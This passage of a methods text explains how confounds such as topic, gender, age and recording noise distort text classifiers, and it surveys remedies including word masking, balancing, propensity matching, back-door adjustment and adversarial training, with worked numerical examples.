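Accuracy can also fall for reasons other than confounding. The blogs were much longer than the conversations and came from a different kind of site, and a word can be a good sign of age in a diary but never come up in a chat. Good accuracy on a second collection doesn't rule out confounding either, because both collections can have the same confound. After training on conversations, RoBERTa was more accurate on the blogs (69%) than on the conversations (64%), but a classifier that relies on shopping words will also transfer well if women write more about shopping in both places.

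A more informative test changes the suspected confound and as little else as possible. *Topics to Avoid* (Kumar, Wintner and colleagues, 2019) reports such a test for classifiers that infer a writer's native language from their English. One dataset consists of essays by applicants to American universities, who had eleven native languages and wrote on one of eight set questions. The researchers removed the essays on one question at a time from the training data and tested the classifier on essays that answered it. Average accuracy was 58.3%, compared with 62.0% when the training data included essays on the same question, so including them helped only slightly.

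The result was very different on their other dataset, which consists of Reddit posts by people with ten native languages. A neural network trained on forums about Europe identified the writer's native language correctly for 52.5% of new posts from those forums, but for only 25.7% of posts by the same kinds of users elsewhere on Reddit. Topic may explain the difference between the datasets, since Swedes on a forum about Europe can write about Sweden, whereas speakers of every language answered the same questions in the examination.

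### Finding topical words

The Reddit posts had no topic labels, so Kumar and colleagues looked for topical words with a method from political science. It compares a word's log-odds in one language group's posts with its log-odds in the posts of all the other groups. To keep rare words from getting extreme scores, the method adds imaginary uses of each word to both counts, in proportion to the word's overall frequency. The usual form of the method then divides the difference in log-odds by its standard error.

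For example, suppose two groups have written a million words each. "Stockholm" occurs 300 times in one and 20 times in the other, while some misspelling occurs 3 times in one and never in the other. If the method adds 32 imaginary uses of "Stockholm" and 0.3 of the misspelling to each group, the differences in log-odds are

ln(332/52) = 1.85 for "Stockholm"

ln(3.3/0.3) = 2.40 for the misspelling

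The standard errors are about 0.15 and 1.91, so the final scores are 12.4 and 1.3. "Stockholm" goes to the top of the list, and the misspelling stays far below it.

On Reddit, the highest-scoring words for Swedish speakers were "sweden", "swedish", "swedes" and "stockholm". Those for Greek speakers included "syriza", a political party. Almost all the top words were names of places, nationalities or politicians. These words show where people live and what they discuss, and have little to do with how a first language affects someone's English.

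To measure how far the network relied on such words, the researchers replaced the top 20 for each language with a blank marker in the test posts. Accuracy on the European forums fell from 52.5% to 32.8%. Masking another 180 words per language lowered it only to 28.5%, so much of the network's accuracy had depended on the top 20 for each language.

Part of the drop in accuracy may come from the masking itself, because the network had not been trained on texts with masked words. When Kumar and colleagues also masked the top 20 words during training, accuracy rose to 38.7%, still almost 14 points below the original.

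The method finds words that distinguish the groups for any reason, so someone still has to decide which words are topical. For example, the top words for German speakers include "also", which means "so" or "therefore" in German. Its frequency may reflect the writers' first language, and masking it would remove the kind of evidence the researchers wanted to keep.

Kumar and colleagues then trained a network to predict a writer's native language while discouraging it from encoding the topical words. On essays with an unfamiliar question, its accuracy was 60.4%, against 58.3% for the ordinary network. On Reddit posts outside the European forums, its accuracy was only 22.9%, against 25.7%. One likely reason is that the topical words also help to predict native language in those posts. Masking the top 20 lowered the ordinary network's accuracy there from 25.7% to 21.0%. The other forums were therefore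 only a partial test for this confound, since Swedes evidently mention Sweden there too.

Newer language models have the same weakness. In *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*, Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025) tested such models on 440 examination essays by speakers of French, German, Italian and Spanish. Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) scored 96.5 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy. When the researchers added a signature with a name and address that suggested the wrong language, the score fell to 24.6, about the level of chance, even though they had instructed the model to ignore signatures.

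Masking names and places restored the score to 95.6. It did not help against misleading remarks that contained no names, such as one about drinking a quick espresso at the bar and never a cappuccino in the afternoon. With these remarks, the score was 28.3 even after masking. Masking is still a common precaution. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) masks names and non-English words before classification to limit the influence of topic.

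These experiments show that the model follows a misleading clue when it gets one, but not that it needed such clues in the original essays, where blanking out the names changed the score only from 96.5 to 96.4. Uluslu and colleagues suspect that the essays contain other cultural references. They also built a system in which several models describe an essay's grammar, vocabulary and idioms, and another model guesses the native language from the descriptions alone. This system scored about 73 with or without misleading remarks. The lost accuracy may have come partly from cultural references and partly from real linguistic evidence that the descriptions left out.

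### Sorting genuine words from spurious ones

Wang and Culotta tried to automate the choice of which words to mask. Their second classifier uses matched sentences to tell spurious words, such as "spielberg", from genuine ones, such as "refreshing".

Their program matches sentences by up to five words on either side of the word being studied. It counts favourable sentences as 1 and unfavourable ones as −1, then subtracts the matching sentence's label from the original's. The sentence with "refreshing" was favourable and its match, with "rare", was unfavourable, so that pair contributes 2. The sentences with "Spielberg" and "kevin" had the same label, so they contribute 0. The average over all the pairs estimates how much the word itself affects the label.

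The estimate depends on how well the contexts match, so the second classifier also receives measures of their similarity, along with the word's original weight. Wang and Culotta trained it on hand-labelled words, 264 of them for the film reviews (174 genuine and 90 spurious). On the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.78 for film reviews, 0.66 for book reviews, 0.82 for abusive comments on Wikipedia and 0.69 for abusive tweets. A version trained on words from a related collection scored between 0.70 and 0.74, so a researcher may not need to label new words for every collection.

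For film reviews, the second classifier gave more weight to the average similarity of the matches (1.3) than to the word's estimated effect (0.8). Perhaps words of praise and blame tend to occur in stock phrases, which are easy to match, while names do not. If so, the second classifier also relies on a shortcut, and might mistake a spurious word in a stock phrase for a genuine one. Wang and Culotta report that many of its actual errors involve rare words with too few good matches.

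They then removed the words that looked most spurious and tested the original classifier on two groups of sentences: those where the spurious words are misleading, as "spielberg" is in an unfavourable review, and those where they point to the right answer. For film reviews, performance improved by up to 0.20 on the same scale in the first group but fell by about as much in the second. Accuracy over both groups together declined because the second group was larger, so a researcher using only that measure would have kept the spurious words.

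The method depends on people recognising genuine words on sight. This is easy for film reviews, because readers know that "refreshing" is praise and "spielberg" is a name. It is much harder for age, gender or depression. Nobody can tell by looking at "the" whether it is a genuine sign of male writing. The pronouns in the Gender Genie seemed plausible signs of female writing until somebody counted them separately in diaries and filters.

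A successor, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), does not need the hand-labelled words. The researchers ask a language model to read unlabelled training texts and propose surface patterns that might be shortcuts, each written as a small program that returns true or false for any text. They keep the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. They then use a language model to remove each pattern from texts without changing the correct label, and measure whether the classifier's prediction changes.

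They applied this to two neural classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Of ten patterns associated with the labels, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither classifier relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although this combination multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten. A strong association between a pattern and a label is therefore not enough to show that a classifier uses the pattern.

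For film reviews, none of the 13 testable patterns affected BERT's predictions. These patterns consisted of words that express opinions, and the edits had to keep the opinion the same. This probably means that BERT can do without any particular word of praise as long as the rest of the sentence is favourable, not that it ignores words of praise.

Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can change more than the pattern. Their method also misses biases of topic and style, because no simple true-or-false rule can express them. It could detect that a classifier relies on "never", but not that the women in a collection wrote more diaries than the men.

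## Balancing and matching the training texts

If the women in a collection wrote more diaries than the men, a researcher can leave out some texts before training so that diaries make up the same share of the women's texts as of the men's. Words typical of diaries then don't help the classifier predict gender.

### Balancing

To balance a collection, the researcher sorts the texts into cells, one for each combination of label and confound, and deletes texts at random from the larger cells. The invented collection of 200 blogs has blogs by 60 women and 40 men in the younger group, and by 40 women and 60 men in the older one. Deleting the blogs of 20 younger women and 20 older men leaves 40 blogs in every cell. The word that 30% of women and 10% of men use should now appear in about 20% of the blogs in each age group, and its weight falls from 0.25 to roughly zero.

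The cells can differ in size as long as the proportion of women is the same for every label. Argamon and colleagues kept nearly three times as many blogs by teenagers as by the oldest group, but women wrote half the blogs in each group.

The stronger the confound, the more texts balancing discards. The table assumes 1,000 texts, 500 for each of two labels, with equal numbers of women and men overall.

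| Women among texts with label A | Women among texts with label B | Smallest cell | Texts left after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 250 | 1,000 |
| 60% | 40% | 200 | 800 |
| 80% | 20% | 100 | 400 |
| 95% | 5% | 25 | 100 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a larger collection of the same kind would not help, because it would still have no women with label B.

Each additional confound also multiplies the number of cells. Two labels and two genders make 4 cells, five age groups bring the number to 20, four genres to 80, and ten topics to 800. A collection of 1,000 texts would average little more than one text per cell, and many cells would be empty.

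### Matching and the propensity score

To match texts, the researcher pairs each one with a text that has the other label and the same or similar values on the confounds, and discards texts without a partner. This suits variables such as age, because the researcher can choose the partner closest in age instead of dividing people into bands. A wide band leaves some confounding. Among people in their seventies, for example, those with dementia may still be older on average than those without.

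Exact partners become rare when there are many confounds, so researchers often match texts on the propensity score instead. This is the probability that a text has a particular label given its confounds, and researchers usually estimate it with logistic regression. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin showed in 1983 that matching on this one number is enough to balance all the confounds that go into it.

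Suppose that 30 of 100 young women with diaries have depression, as do 60 of 200 older men with political blogs. All 300 have a score of 0.30, so a depressed young woman may be paired with a healthy older man. Among bloggers with this score, young women make up a third of both the depressed (30 of 90) and the healthy (70 of 210), so the two groups are balanced even when the members of a pair differ.

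The balance is only as good as the estimated scores, so researchers should compare the confounds in the two groups again after matching.

### Each word as a treatment

Paul (2017), in *Feature Selection as Causal Inference*, used propensity scores to find words that express sentiment in reviews. Paul paired texts that contain a word with texts that don't and compared their labels, instead of pairing texts with different labels. In the language of medical trials, the word is the treatment, the reviews are the patients, and the sentiment is the outcome.

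In Paul's example, the neutral word "drive-thru" will be associated with unfavourable restaurant reviews if fast-food restaurants get poor ratings. For each word, a logistic regression estimates how likely a review is to contain it, given the review's other words. The method then matches each review that contains the word with one that doesn't but has a similar estimated probability. For "drive-thru", most of the matched reviews should also be of fast-food restaurants, although nobody has recorded the type of restaurant.

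McNemar's test then checks whether the labels differ within pairs. The standard version uses only the pairs whose labels differ. If only the review with "horrible" is unfavourable in 30 pairs, and only its partner is unfavourable in 5, the statistic is (30 − 5)²/(30 + 5) = 17.9. By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty.

The formula printed in the paper instead compares the number of unfavourable reviews with the word to the number of favourable reviews without it. If 80 of 100 reviews with the word and 80 of 100 without it are unfavourable, these numbers are 80 and 20, so the test would flag a word that makes no difference. If the experiments used the formula as printed, their results may understate how well matching can work.

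Paul tested the method on 20,000 reviews of doctors, 50,000 of films and 100,000 of products, with equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable ones. Sentiment classifiers used the words ranked highest by either the matching method or an ordinary chi-squared test, which measures raw association. Averaged over word lists of different lengths, matching scored higher by 0.021 on reviews of the same kind as the training texts and by 0.053 on reviews of another kind, on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. The larger gain on other kinds of review would be expected if matching removes confounds specific to one collection.

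However, most of both gains came from the film reviews. When classifiers were trained and tested on the same kind of review, the score rose from 0.742 to 0.809 for films, hardly changed for doctors (0.856 to 0.857) and fell slightly for products (0.828 to 0.823). Classifiers trained on films also improved by 0.10 on doctors and 0.17 on products. No other combination of training and test reviews changed by more than about 0.03.

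The word lists became easier to interpret. "Excellent" was among the top five words in all three collections with matching and in none with the chi-squared test. But "said", which reviewers of doctors tend to use when complaining about office staff, dropped only from fifth place to tenth. Loose matching may be one reason. Paul recommends letting partners differ by up to two standard deviations of the score, and one review with "said" had a score of 0.63 while its partner had 0.50.

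The method is slow because every word needs its own logistic regression. Even after Paul removed words that occurred in less than 0.5% of the reviews, the three collections had 7,889 words between them, and each setting required refitting the models.

Matching texts on their other words would also be hard to apply to age or depression. Depression can affect many words in a blog, so this would pair blogs that show similar signs of depression. "Tired" could then seem unrelated to depression even if depressed people write it far more often.

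### Matching comments by the post they answer

Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Implicit Gender Bias*, trained a classifier to predict whether a Facebook comment was addressed to a woman or a man. They reasoned that a comment is likely to contain bias if it reveals the addressee's gender. But comments also depend on the post they answer. "UR hot!" is unsolicited under a post about tennis, but not under one that asks "Do I look ok?" If women ask that question more often than men, the classifier will learn to associate the reply with women, even if the people who wrote it were not biased.

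The comments were addressed to 412 members of the US Congress and 105 other public figures. Posts by the women in Congress used words such as "sexual" and "assault" more, and posts by the men "Iran" and "spending". Field and Tsvetkov matched the posts in three steps:

1. A neural network estimated from each post the probability that a woman had written it.
2. Each woman's post was paired with the man's post that had the closest probability, and posts without a close enough partner were dropped.
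3. Comments were deleted at random until both posts in a pair had the same number.

This reduced the training data from 6.9 million comments to 256,000 (less than 4%) for the politicians, and from 4.2 million to 77,000 (less than 2%) for the other public figures.

The matching made the posts more alike. Field and Tsvetkov scored how strongly each word in the posts was associated with one gender, using the log-odds method that Kumar and colleagues had applied to Reddit. For the politicians, the two most extreme scores fell from 34.0 to 7.7 and from 17.9 to 8.5. These scores also shrink when there are fewer texts, but they stayed larger in a random sample of the same size as the matched set.

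After matching, accuracy on comments to new public figures fell from 63.8% to 56.0%. Part of the original accuracy may have come from the topics of the posts, but the matched classifier was also trained on far fewer comments. Training another classifier on a random sample of the same size would help separate the two explanations.

Some confounds were impossible to match. The collection has nine female tennis players and only one male, so "tennis" predicts a female addressee. Massachusetts has only one senior senator. Field and Tsvetkov instead trained the classifier to ignore personal traits like these. They also note that they did not account for photos and videos in the posts, which could explain some comments about appearance.

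### Dementia and the "Cookie Theft" picture

In a common test of language, people describe a drawing of a boy stealing cookies while a sink overflows. The Pitt corpus contains recordings and transcripts of such descriptions, which the University of Pittsburgh collected in the 1980s from people with and without dementia. Luz, Haider and colleagues selected part of the corpus for a public competition called ADReSS, which they describe in *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech* (2020).

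They wanted to avoid repeated appearances by the same person, differences in sound quality, and unequal distributions of age and gender. Age mattered most because it is the main risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. The table gives the number of recordings by age, from figures in Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026), *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*. It leaves out two people of unknown age.

| Age | Pitt, dementia | Pitt, control | ADReSS, dementia | ADReSS, control |
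|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 28 | 68 | 15 | 15 |
| 60–69 | 95 | 102 | 36 | 36 |
| 70–79 | 134 | 68 | 27 | 27 |
| 80 or over | 50 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A classifier trained on the whole Pitt corpus could do fairly well by recognising the speech of older people. Gender was a smaller problem, since women made 61% of the recordings in the dementia group and 63% of the others.

*Temporal Integration of Text Transcripts and Acoustic Features for Alzheimer's Diagnosis* (Martinc, Haider and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers excluded the noisiest recordings, kept one per person, and matched people by gender and five-year age band. This left 78 people with dementia and 78 without, although one of the patients turned out to have only mild cognitive impairment.

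The resulting test set has only 48 people. Martinc and colleagues classified 89.6% of them correctly using words and phrases alone and 93.8% using their best combination of methods, a difference of two people.

Later studies found that matching by age and gender had left other differences. *Influence of the Interviewer on the Automatic Assessment of Alzheimer's Disease* (Pérez-Toro, Bayerl and colleagues, 2021) used ADReSSo, a successor with 237 recordings. Its classifier was 85% accurate with the speech of both the interviewer and the participant, and still 78% accurate with the interviewer's speech alone. Interviewers may give more prompts to people who struggle, or may speak differently to people they know to be ill. In either case, a word with a large weight could come from the interviewer. *Comparing Pre-trained and Feature-Based Models for Prediction of Alzheimer's Disease* (Balagopalan,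 Eyre and colleagues, 2021) avoided this by using only the participants' part of the transcripts, though prompts can still influence what participants say.

Background noise was another confound, which the organisers reduced by removing noise from the recordings. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on only the silent parts of the recordings. It was 98.9% accurate on the original Pitt recordings but 56.7% accurate on ADReSS. When they cleaned the Pitt recordings without balancing anything, accuracy fell to 63.1%, so noise removal probably explains most of the difference. This confound affects classifiers that use sound, but not those that use only transcripts.

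The successor dataset also seems less well matched by age. *Predicting dementia from spontaneous speech using large language models* reports that the two groups in ADReSSo had almost the same average age. But according to the counts in Sun and colleagues, 28% of the people with dementia were 75 or older, compared with 8% of the controls. If we assume each person's age was the midpoint of their age band, the people with dementia were about three years older on average.

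### What balancing cannot do

Matching balances only the variables the researcher has measured, whereas random assignment would also balance those nobody has thought of. *Multilingual Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech* (2023), from the organisers of a later competition with the same kind of data, argues that adjusting for education was unnecessary because it correlates with age and gender. But people of the same age and gender can have very different amounts of schooling. If those with less schooling are more often diagnosed with dementia and also describe pictures differently, education remains a confound. *Alzheimer's Dementia Detection Using Perplexity from Paired Large Language Models* (2025) therefore also balanced a new selection from the same corpus by years of education.

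Balancing can also hide an interaction, as with the invented word that is more common among younger women than older women but more common among older men than younger men. But a balanced collection at least has enough texts in every cell to compare the rates separately.

An interaction might also explain a result in Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025), *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*. They trained BERT on transcripts from the Pitt corpus and found that it detected dementia better in one gender than in the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was 0.055 in the original data and 0.068 after they balanced gender perfectly across the labels. They attribute the gap to confounding by gender, but gender cannot help to predict dementia in the balanced data. Dementia may instead affect women's and men's descriptions differently.

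Finally, a balanced collection is an artificial sample of the population. Half the people in ADReSS have dementia, and none are over 80, although the disease is most common among the very old. ADReSS also has few borderline cases. On a standard 30-point test of mental ability, the people with dementia in the training set averaged 17 and the others 29.

Balancing the training data may make classifiers less useful on other data. In Sun and colleagues' tests on an independent set of 56 recordings, classifiers trained on the full, uncleaned Pitt corpus did best. But these classifiers used sound, and the balanced sets were also smaller and in most cases cleaned, so balancing may not be the reason they did worse.

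Having equal numbers of ill and healthy people in a collection also affects how often a positive prediction is correct. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 90% of people with dementia and 90% of people without it. Of the people it labels as having dementia, 90% have it in a balanced collection, but only 32% have it in a population where 5% of people have dementia.

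## Controlling for confounds inside the model

Balancing and matching discard texts, and with several confounds they can discard most of a collection. If the confounds are recorded, a researcher can instead keep every text and include the confounds in the model along with the words.

### One regression per word

*Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* does this in the simplest way. The researchers collected status updates from Facebook volunteers, most of whom had also taken a personality test. They kept the 74,859 people who had given their age and gender and had written at least 1,000 words. At least 1% of these people used each of 24,530 words and phrases. For each word or phrase, the researchers fitted a separate linear regression:

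trait = constant + *b*₁ × word + *b*₂ × age + *b*₃ × woman

The number of interest is *b*₁, which describes how the trait varies with use of the word among people of the same age and gender. Age and gender are covariates, variables included only so that the model can hold them fixed. When the researchers studied gender itself, they adjusted for age, and vice versa.

Because each regression contains only one word, no word can lose its weight to a synonym. The researchers wanted to know which words are individually most associated with a trait, whereas a classifier finds the combination of words that best predicts it. With so many regressions, some words will look important by chance, so the researchers divided a significance threshold of 0.001 by the number of tests. With 20,000 words, an association counted as significant only if chance alone would produce one that strong less than once in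 twenty million tests.

The volunteers were 23 years old on average, and 62% were women. The published coefficients are all adjusted for the covariates, so readers can't tell which words would have ranked differently without the adjustment. Suppose a word's use correlates at 0.10 with conscientiousness and 0.40 with age, and age correlates at 0.20 with conscientiousness. In a model with the word and age as its two features, the word's weight is (0.10 − 0.20 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.40²) = 0.02, so most of the raw association disappears.

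An earlier study by Yarkoni, which the Facebook researchers describe, did not adjust for age or gender. About 75% of its 406 bloggers were women, and the more agreeable bloggers wrote "hug" more often. If women score higher on agreeableness and also write "hug" more often than men, gender could explain part of that finding.

A covariate removes only the kind of relationship that the model allows for. The Facebook regressions have a single term for age, so they adjust only for a straight-line relationship between age and a trait. But students aged 19 to 22 used "semester" and "college" more than younger or older people did. If a trait also peaks or dips at that age, the weight on "semester" can reflect the part of the age pattern that the straight line misses. Entering age as several groups, or adding age squared, would reduce this problem.

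The Facebook regressions are linear, so comparing a word's weight with and without the covariates would show how much confounding the covariates removed. In a logistic regression, noncollapsibility can also change the weight. In the example where adding gender raised a word's weight from 0.60 to 1.10 without any confounding, a linear regression would give the word a weight of 0.15 with or without gender.

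### Different weights for women and men

The Facebook regressions give each word one weight for everybody. To let the weight differ by gender, the researcher adds a feature that multiplies the word by gender. For the invented figures on "husband" (4% of teenagers of either gender use it, 44% of older women and 12% of older men), a logistic regression on equally large groups gives

log-odds of "older" = −0.09 + 1.19 × husband − 0.45 × woman + 1.75 × husband × woman

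where "husband" is 1 if the person uses the word and "woman" is 1 for women.

The weight of 1.19 applies only to men, because the last term is zero for them. The word's weight for women is 1.19 plus the interaction coefficient of 1.75, or 2.94. If the researcher had coded men as 1 and women as 0, the model would have given 2.94 as the word's own weight instead. Coding women as ½ and men as −½ makes the word's own weight an overall one, the average of 1.19 and 2.94.

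The −0.45 compares women and men who don't use "husband". Many of the older women do use it, so the women who don't are disproportionately teenagers. The −0.45 can't mean that the women in this collection are younger overall, because women and men are equally old.

When a model includes an interaction between a word and age, the word's own weight applies to people aged zero unless the researcher first subtracts a typical age, such as 23, from everyone's age.

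An interaction can appear on one scale and not on another. Suppose a word raises the chance of a label from 10% to 20% among men and from 50% to 60% among women. The difference is ten points for both, so the interaction term in a linear regression is zero. In log-odds, the differences are 0.81 and 0.41, so the interaction term in a logistic regression is −0.41. Giving the four percentages next to the weights lets readers see that the interaction depends on the scale.

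Adding an interaction with gender for every word doubles the number of word features and amounts to training separate classifiers for women and men. How well the data support each interaction depends on how many women and how many men used the word. A penalty on large weights pulls poorly supported interactions towards zero, so a small interaction is weak evidence that women and men use the word alike.

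### Averaging over the confound

Age and gender are often on record for the training texts but not for new ones. Landeiro and Culotta, in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016), propose a method for this situation. They train a logistic regression on the words together with the confound. To classify a new text, they calculate the probability of the label for every possible value of the confound and average the results, weighting each value by how common it was in the training data:

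*P*(label | words) = Σ *P*(label | words, *z*) × *P*(*z*)

Suppose a classifier predicts whether Twitter users live in New York or Los Angeles. A user's words add 0.5 to the log-odds of New York, being a man adds 1, and being a woman subtracts 1. The probability of New York is then 0.82 for a man and 0.38 for a woman with these words. If half the training users are men, the classifier averages the two probabilities and gives 0.60 for everyone who writes these words.

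The formula is called back-door adjustment. Judea Pearl introduced it to estimate causal effects, but Landeiro and Culotta use it only for prediction. They remark that it would be strange to say that using a term causes someone to have a label.

### Why the weights of gendered words shrink

The weights change because the model has a feature for gender during training, so words such as "makeup" no longer have to stand in for it. This removes the omitted-variable bias. The averaging happens after training and can't change the weights.

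However, one extra feature may not be enough to control for a confound when a model has thousands of word features and an L2 penalty. Suppose women's scores must be 2 lower than men's, and a hundred words each occur in every woman's tweets and in no man's. The gender feature is then one of 101 identical features. The penalty is smallest when all 101 have the same weight, so gender accounts for about 1% of the difference and the words for the other 99%.

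Landeiro and Culotta avoid this by giving the gender feature a larger value. If its value for women is 10 instead of 1, a weight a tenth as large has the same effect on the score, and the penalty on that weight is a hundred times smaller. In the example, gender accounts for half of the difference with a value of 10 and 99% with a value of 100. Real words are much weaker signs of gender, so the gender feature should account for most of the difference at smaller values.

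The paper compares the effect to a problem with an early self-driving system. The road where the system trained had a ditch alongside it, which was such a good guide that the system learned too little from everything else and drove badly where there was no ditch. The paper's method deliberately adds gender to the model to produce the same effect, so that the model learns little from words that only indicate gender.

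Adding gender as one more penalised feature among thousands may therefore hardly adjust for it. Anyone who wants to interpret the weights is safer leaving the confounds unpenalised, which many programs allow.

### Tweets, film reviews and parliament

To test the method, Landeiro and Culotta collected tweets by 6,000 people in New York and Los Angeles and inferred their gender from their first names. They selected users so that the link between gender and city differed between the training and test data. In the most extreme case, 90% of the men in the training data lived in New York, compared with 10% of the men in the test data. In every case, half of the users in each set were men and half lived in New York.

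The accuracy of an ordinary logistic regression fell from 85% to 60% as the shift grew. In one setting, the strong version of the adjustment, which gives the gender feature a value of 10, raised accuracy from 60% to 81%. With a value of 1, the method was about 15 points less accurate under large shifts. When there was no shift, the strong adjustment lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

Landeiro and Culotta compared the adjustment with three other methods. Subsampling, which balances the data by deleting users, did about as well as the strong adjustment under large shifts. Matching, which paired users of the same gender from different cities and trained the classifier to tell them apart, did no better than ordinary logistic regression. A model that predicted city and gender together, then added up the probabilities for each city, was up to 30 points worse than the strong adjustment. They suspect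 this model had too few examples to learn both at once.

The results differed for 50,000 film reviews, where the label was whether the review was favourable and the confound was whether the film was horror. Only 5% of the favourable reviews were of horror films, so subsampling had to delete most of the data and was about ten points less accurate than the other methods. The adjusted models were again the most robust, but the gains were smaller because there were few horror films.

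The third experiment used a real change of government in Canada, from the Liberals in the 36th Parliament to the Conservatives in the 39th. A classifier trained to recognise Liberals from speeches in the 36th Parliament may instead learn how governing parties talk. Adjustment cannot solve this with data from that parliament alone, because every Liberal belonged to the governing party and no Conservative did. The researchers therefore added speakers from the 39th Parliament to the training data a few at a time. With five of these speakers, subsampling was 5 to 15 points more accurate than the other methods. With 58 or more, the strong adjustment was more accurate than subsampling, and its final lead was 1 point.

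In their later paper, Landeiro and Culotta also looked for shifts that occurred naturally. They predicted the party of members of the US Congress from tweets, with healthcare as a possible confounding topic. They trained classifiers on tweets from late 2013 and tested them on periods up to August 2016. The correlation between party and topic differed by up to 0.4 between training and test data. At the largest difference, an ordinary classifier's score on a standard measure had fallen from 0.785 to 0.64, and the adjusted classifier scored about 0.08 higher.

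### What happened to the weights

Landeiro and Culotta examined the weights of the Twitter classifiers when 90% of the New Yorkers in the training data were men. They chose the ten words most strongly linked to city, such as "brooklyn", "dodgers" and "socal", and the ten most strongly linked to gender, such as "makeup", "bestie" and "leggings". Adjustment slightly reduced the weights of the city words and moved those of the gender words close to zero, with the strong version moving them further.

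Some of the roughly 22,000 words had a weight with one sign in the whole collection and the opposite sign among both women and men, as in Simpson's paradox. In the ordinary classifier, the number of these words rose quickly as the link between gender and city became extreme, but with the strong adjustment it stayed roughly constant. Adjustment therefore corrected the direction of some weights as well as shrinking others.

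This is good evidence that the method changes the intended words, but it doesn't make each weight an adjusted association in the strict sense. Each word's weight still depends on the thousands of other words in the model and on how the penalty spreads weight across related words. If the weight for "brooklyn" falls a little after adjustment, some of the drop may come from removing confounding by gender, and some may be a side effect of the penalty.

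### Residualising

Another way to control for confounds is residualising, in which the model first explains as much of the outcome as it can from the confounds, then uses the text to explain the remainder. If a course's subject, level and timetable predict that 40 students will enrol and 60 do, the model uses the words in the course description to explain only the extra 20.

Simple residualising tends to underestimate word weights. Suppose all variables have a standard deviation of 1, a word's correct weight is 1, and its correlation with the confound is 0.6. Predicting the outcome from the confound alone attributes everything the word and the confound share to the confound. The word's weight for predicting the remainder is then 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The researcher can recover the correct weight by also subtracting from the word's count the part that the confound predicts.

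Pryzant, Shen and colleagues (2018) built a neural version in *Deconfounded Lexicon Induction for Interpretable Social Science*. One network predicts the outcome from the confounds. A second turns the text into a short list of numbers, called an encoding. A final network combines the encoding with the first network's prediction, and training adjusts all three networks together. The final network can therefore change how much the confounds contribute to the prediction, and can represent interactions between the confounds and the text.

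### Training against an adversary

Pryzant and colleagues also tried a method that works on the encoding itself. One network predicts the outcome from the encoding, while another, the adversary, predicts the confounds from it. Training improves the adversary's predictions as usual, but the part that encodes the text receives the adversary's corrections with the sign reversed. This trains the encoder to produce encodings that help predict the outcome but reveal little about the confounds. Kumar and colleagues used a related idea to train their native-language classifier not to encode topical words.

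To get a word list from either method, Pryzant and colleagues ranked the words by how much the trained network used them. They judged a list of 150 words by how much it improved predictions that already took the confounds into account, and by how weakly its words were associated with the confounds. They tested the methods on three collections:

| Texts | Outcome | Confounds |
|---|---|---|
| 189,486 complaints to a US consumer finance agency | A response within 15 days | Type of issue, financial product |
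| 141,753 course offerings at Stanford University | Number of students enrolled | Subject, level, requirements met, final exam, start time, days |
| 59,487 health products on Rakuten, a Japanese shopping site | Sales | Price, seller |

For each collection, one of the new methods gave a better list than several kinds of regression and two common measures of association. However, the neural methods did not always beat the simpler ones. For the courses, the adversarial method did best, but neural residualising did worse than both ordinary residualising and a plain regression with the confounds as extra features.

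Controlling for subject changed the top words for the courses. The top words from a regression on text alone included "programming", "chemical", "prerequisites" and "introduction", which mostly indicate the subject and level. The adversary's list included "future", "eating", "guest", "sexual" and "project", which Pryzant and colleagues see as appeals to variety and to common student interests.

The course-description analysis was meant to show how the writing of a description persuades students, but "eating" and "sexual" may reflect what a course covers more than how it is described. Controlling for department doesn't solve this, because courses in the same department can have very different topics. An adversary can penalise only the confounds that someone has recorded, and the Rakuten data had no product category. The adversary's list there contains the Japanese words for "protein", "dessert",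 "soy" and "tablet" alongside polite prefixes.

The rankings also don't show the direction of a word's effect. A high rank for "ma'am" shows that the network uses the word to predict whether a complaint gets a timely answer, but the rank alone is equally consistent with the word speeding up the answer or delaying it. To find out which, a researcher would have to compare complaints with and without the word, holding the product and issue fixed.

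### Badly measured confounds

All these methods assume the confound is recorded correctly. In the invented blogs with the 60–40 skew, the word that 30% of women and 10% of men use has a weight of 0.25 towards "young", which falls to zero when gender is in the model. Now suppose the researcher guesses gender from first names and is wrong for 20% of the women and 20% of the men. The table shows how many people use the word in each recorded group.

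| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as women | 27.1% | 24.5% |
| Recorded as men | 15.5% | 12.9% |

The word still seems to indicate youth within each recorded gender, because the younger people in both groups include more actual women. With recorded gender in the model, the word's weight is about 0.17, so the adjustment has removed only a third of the bias.

More data makes this worse in one respect. A weight of 0.17 could easily arise by chance with 200 blogs, but with 20,000 it is more than four standard errors from zero, and a researcher could confidently report that younger people use the word more than older people of the same gender. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated this problem in psychological research. False positives were most common when samples were large and the measurements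 moderately reliable, and in some cases the error rate approached 100%. They recommend structural equation models, which estimate measurement error along with the other parameters but need some information about how reliable the measurements are.

Facebook volunteers state their own age and gender, which is probably more accurate than guessing from names. But in a sample this large, even small differences that age and gender do not fully capture, such as in education or marriage, could produce significant coefficients. When the researchers repeated their gender analysis on random subsets, using a less strict threshold, 7 words and phrases were significant with 500 people and 13,152 with 50,000.

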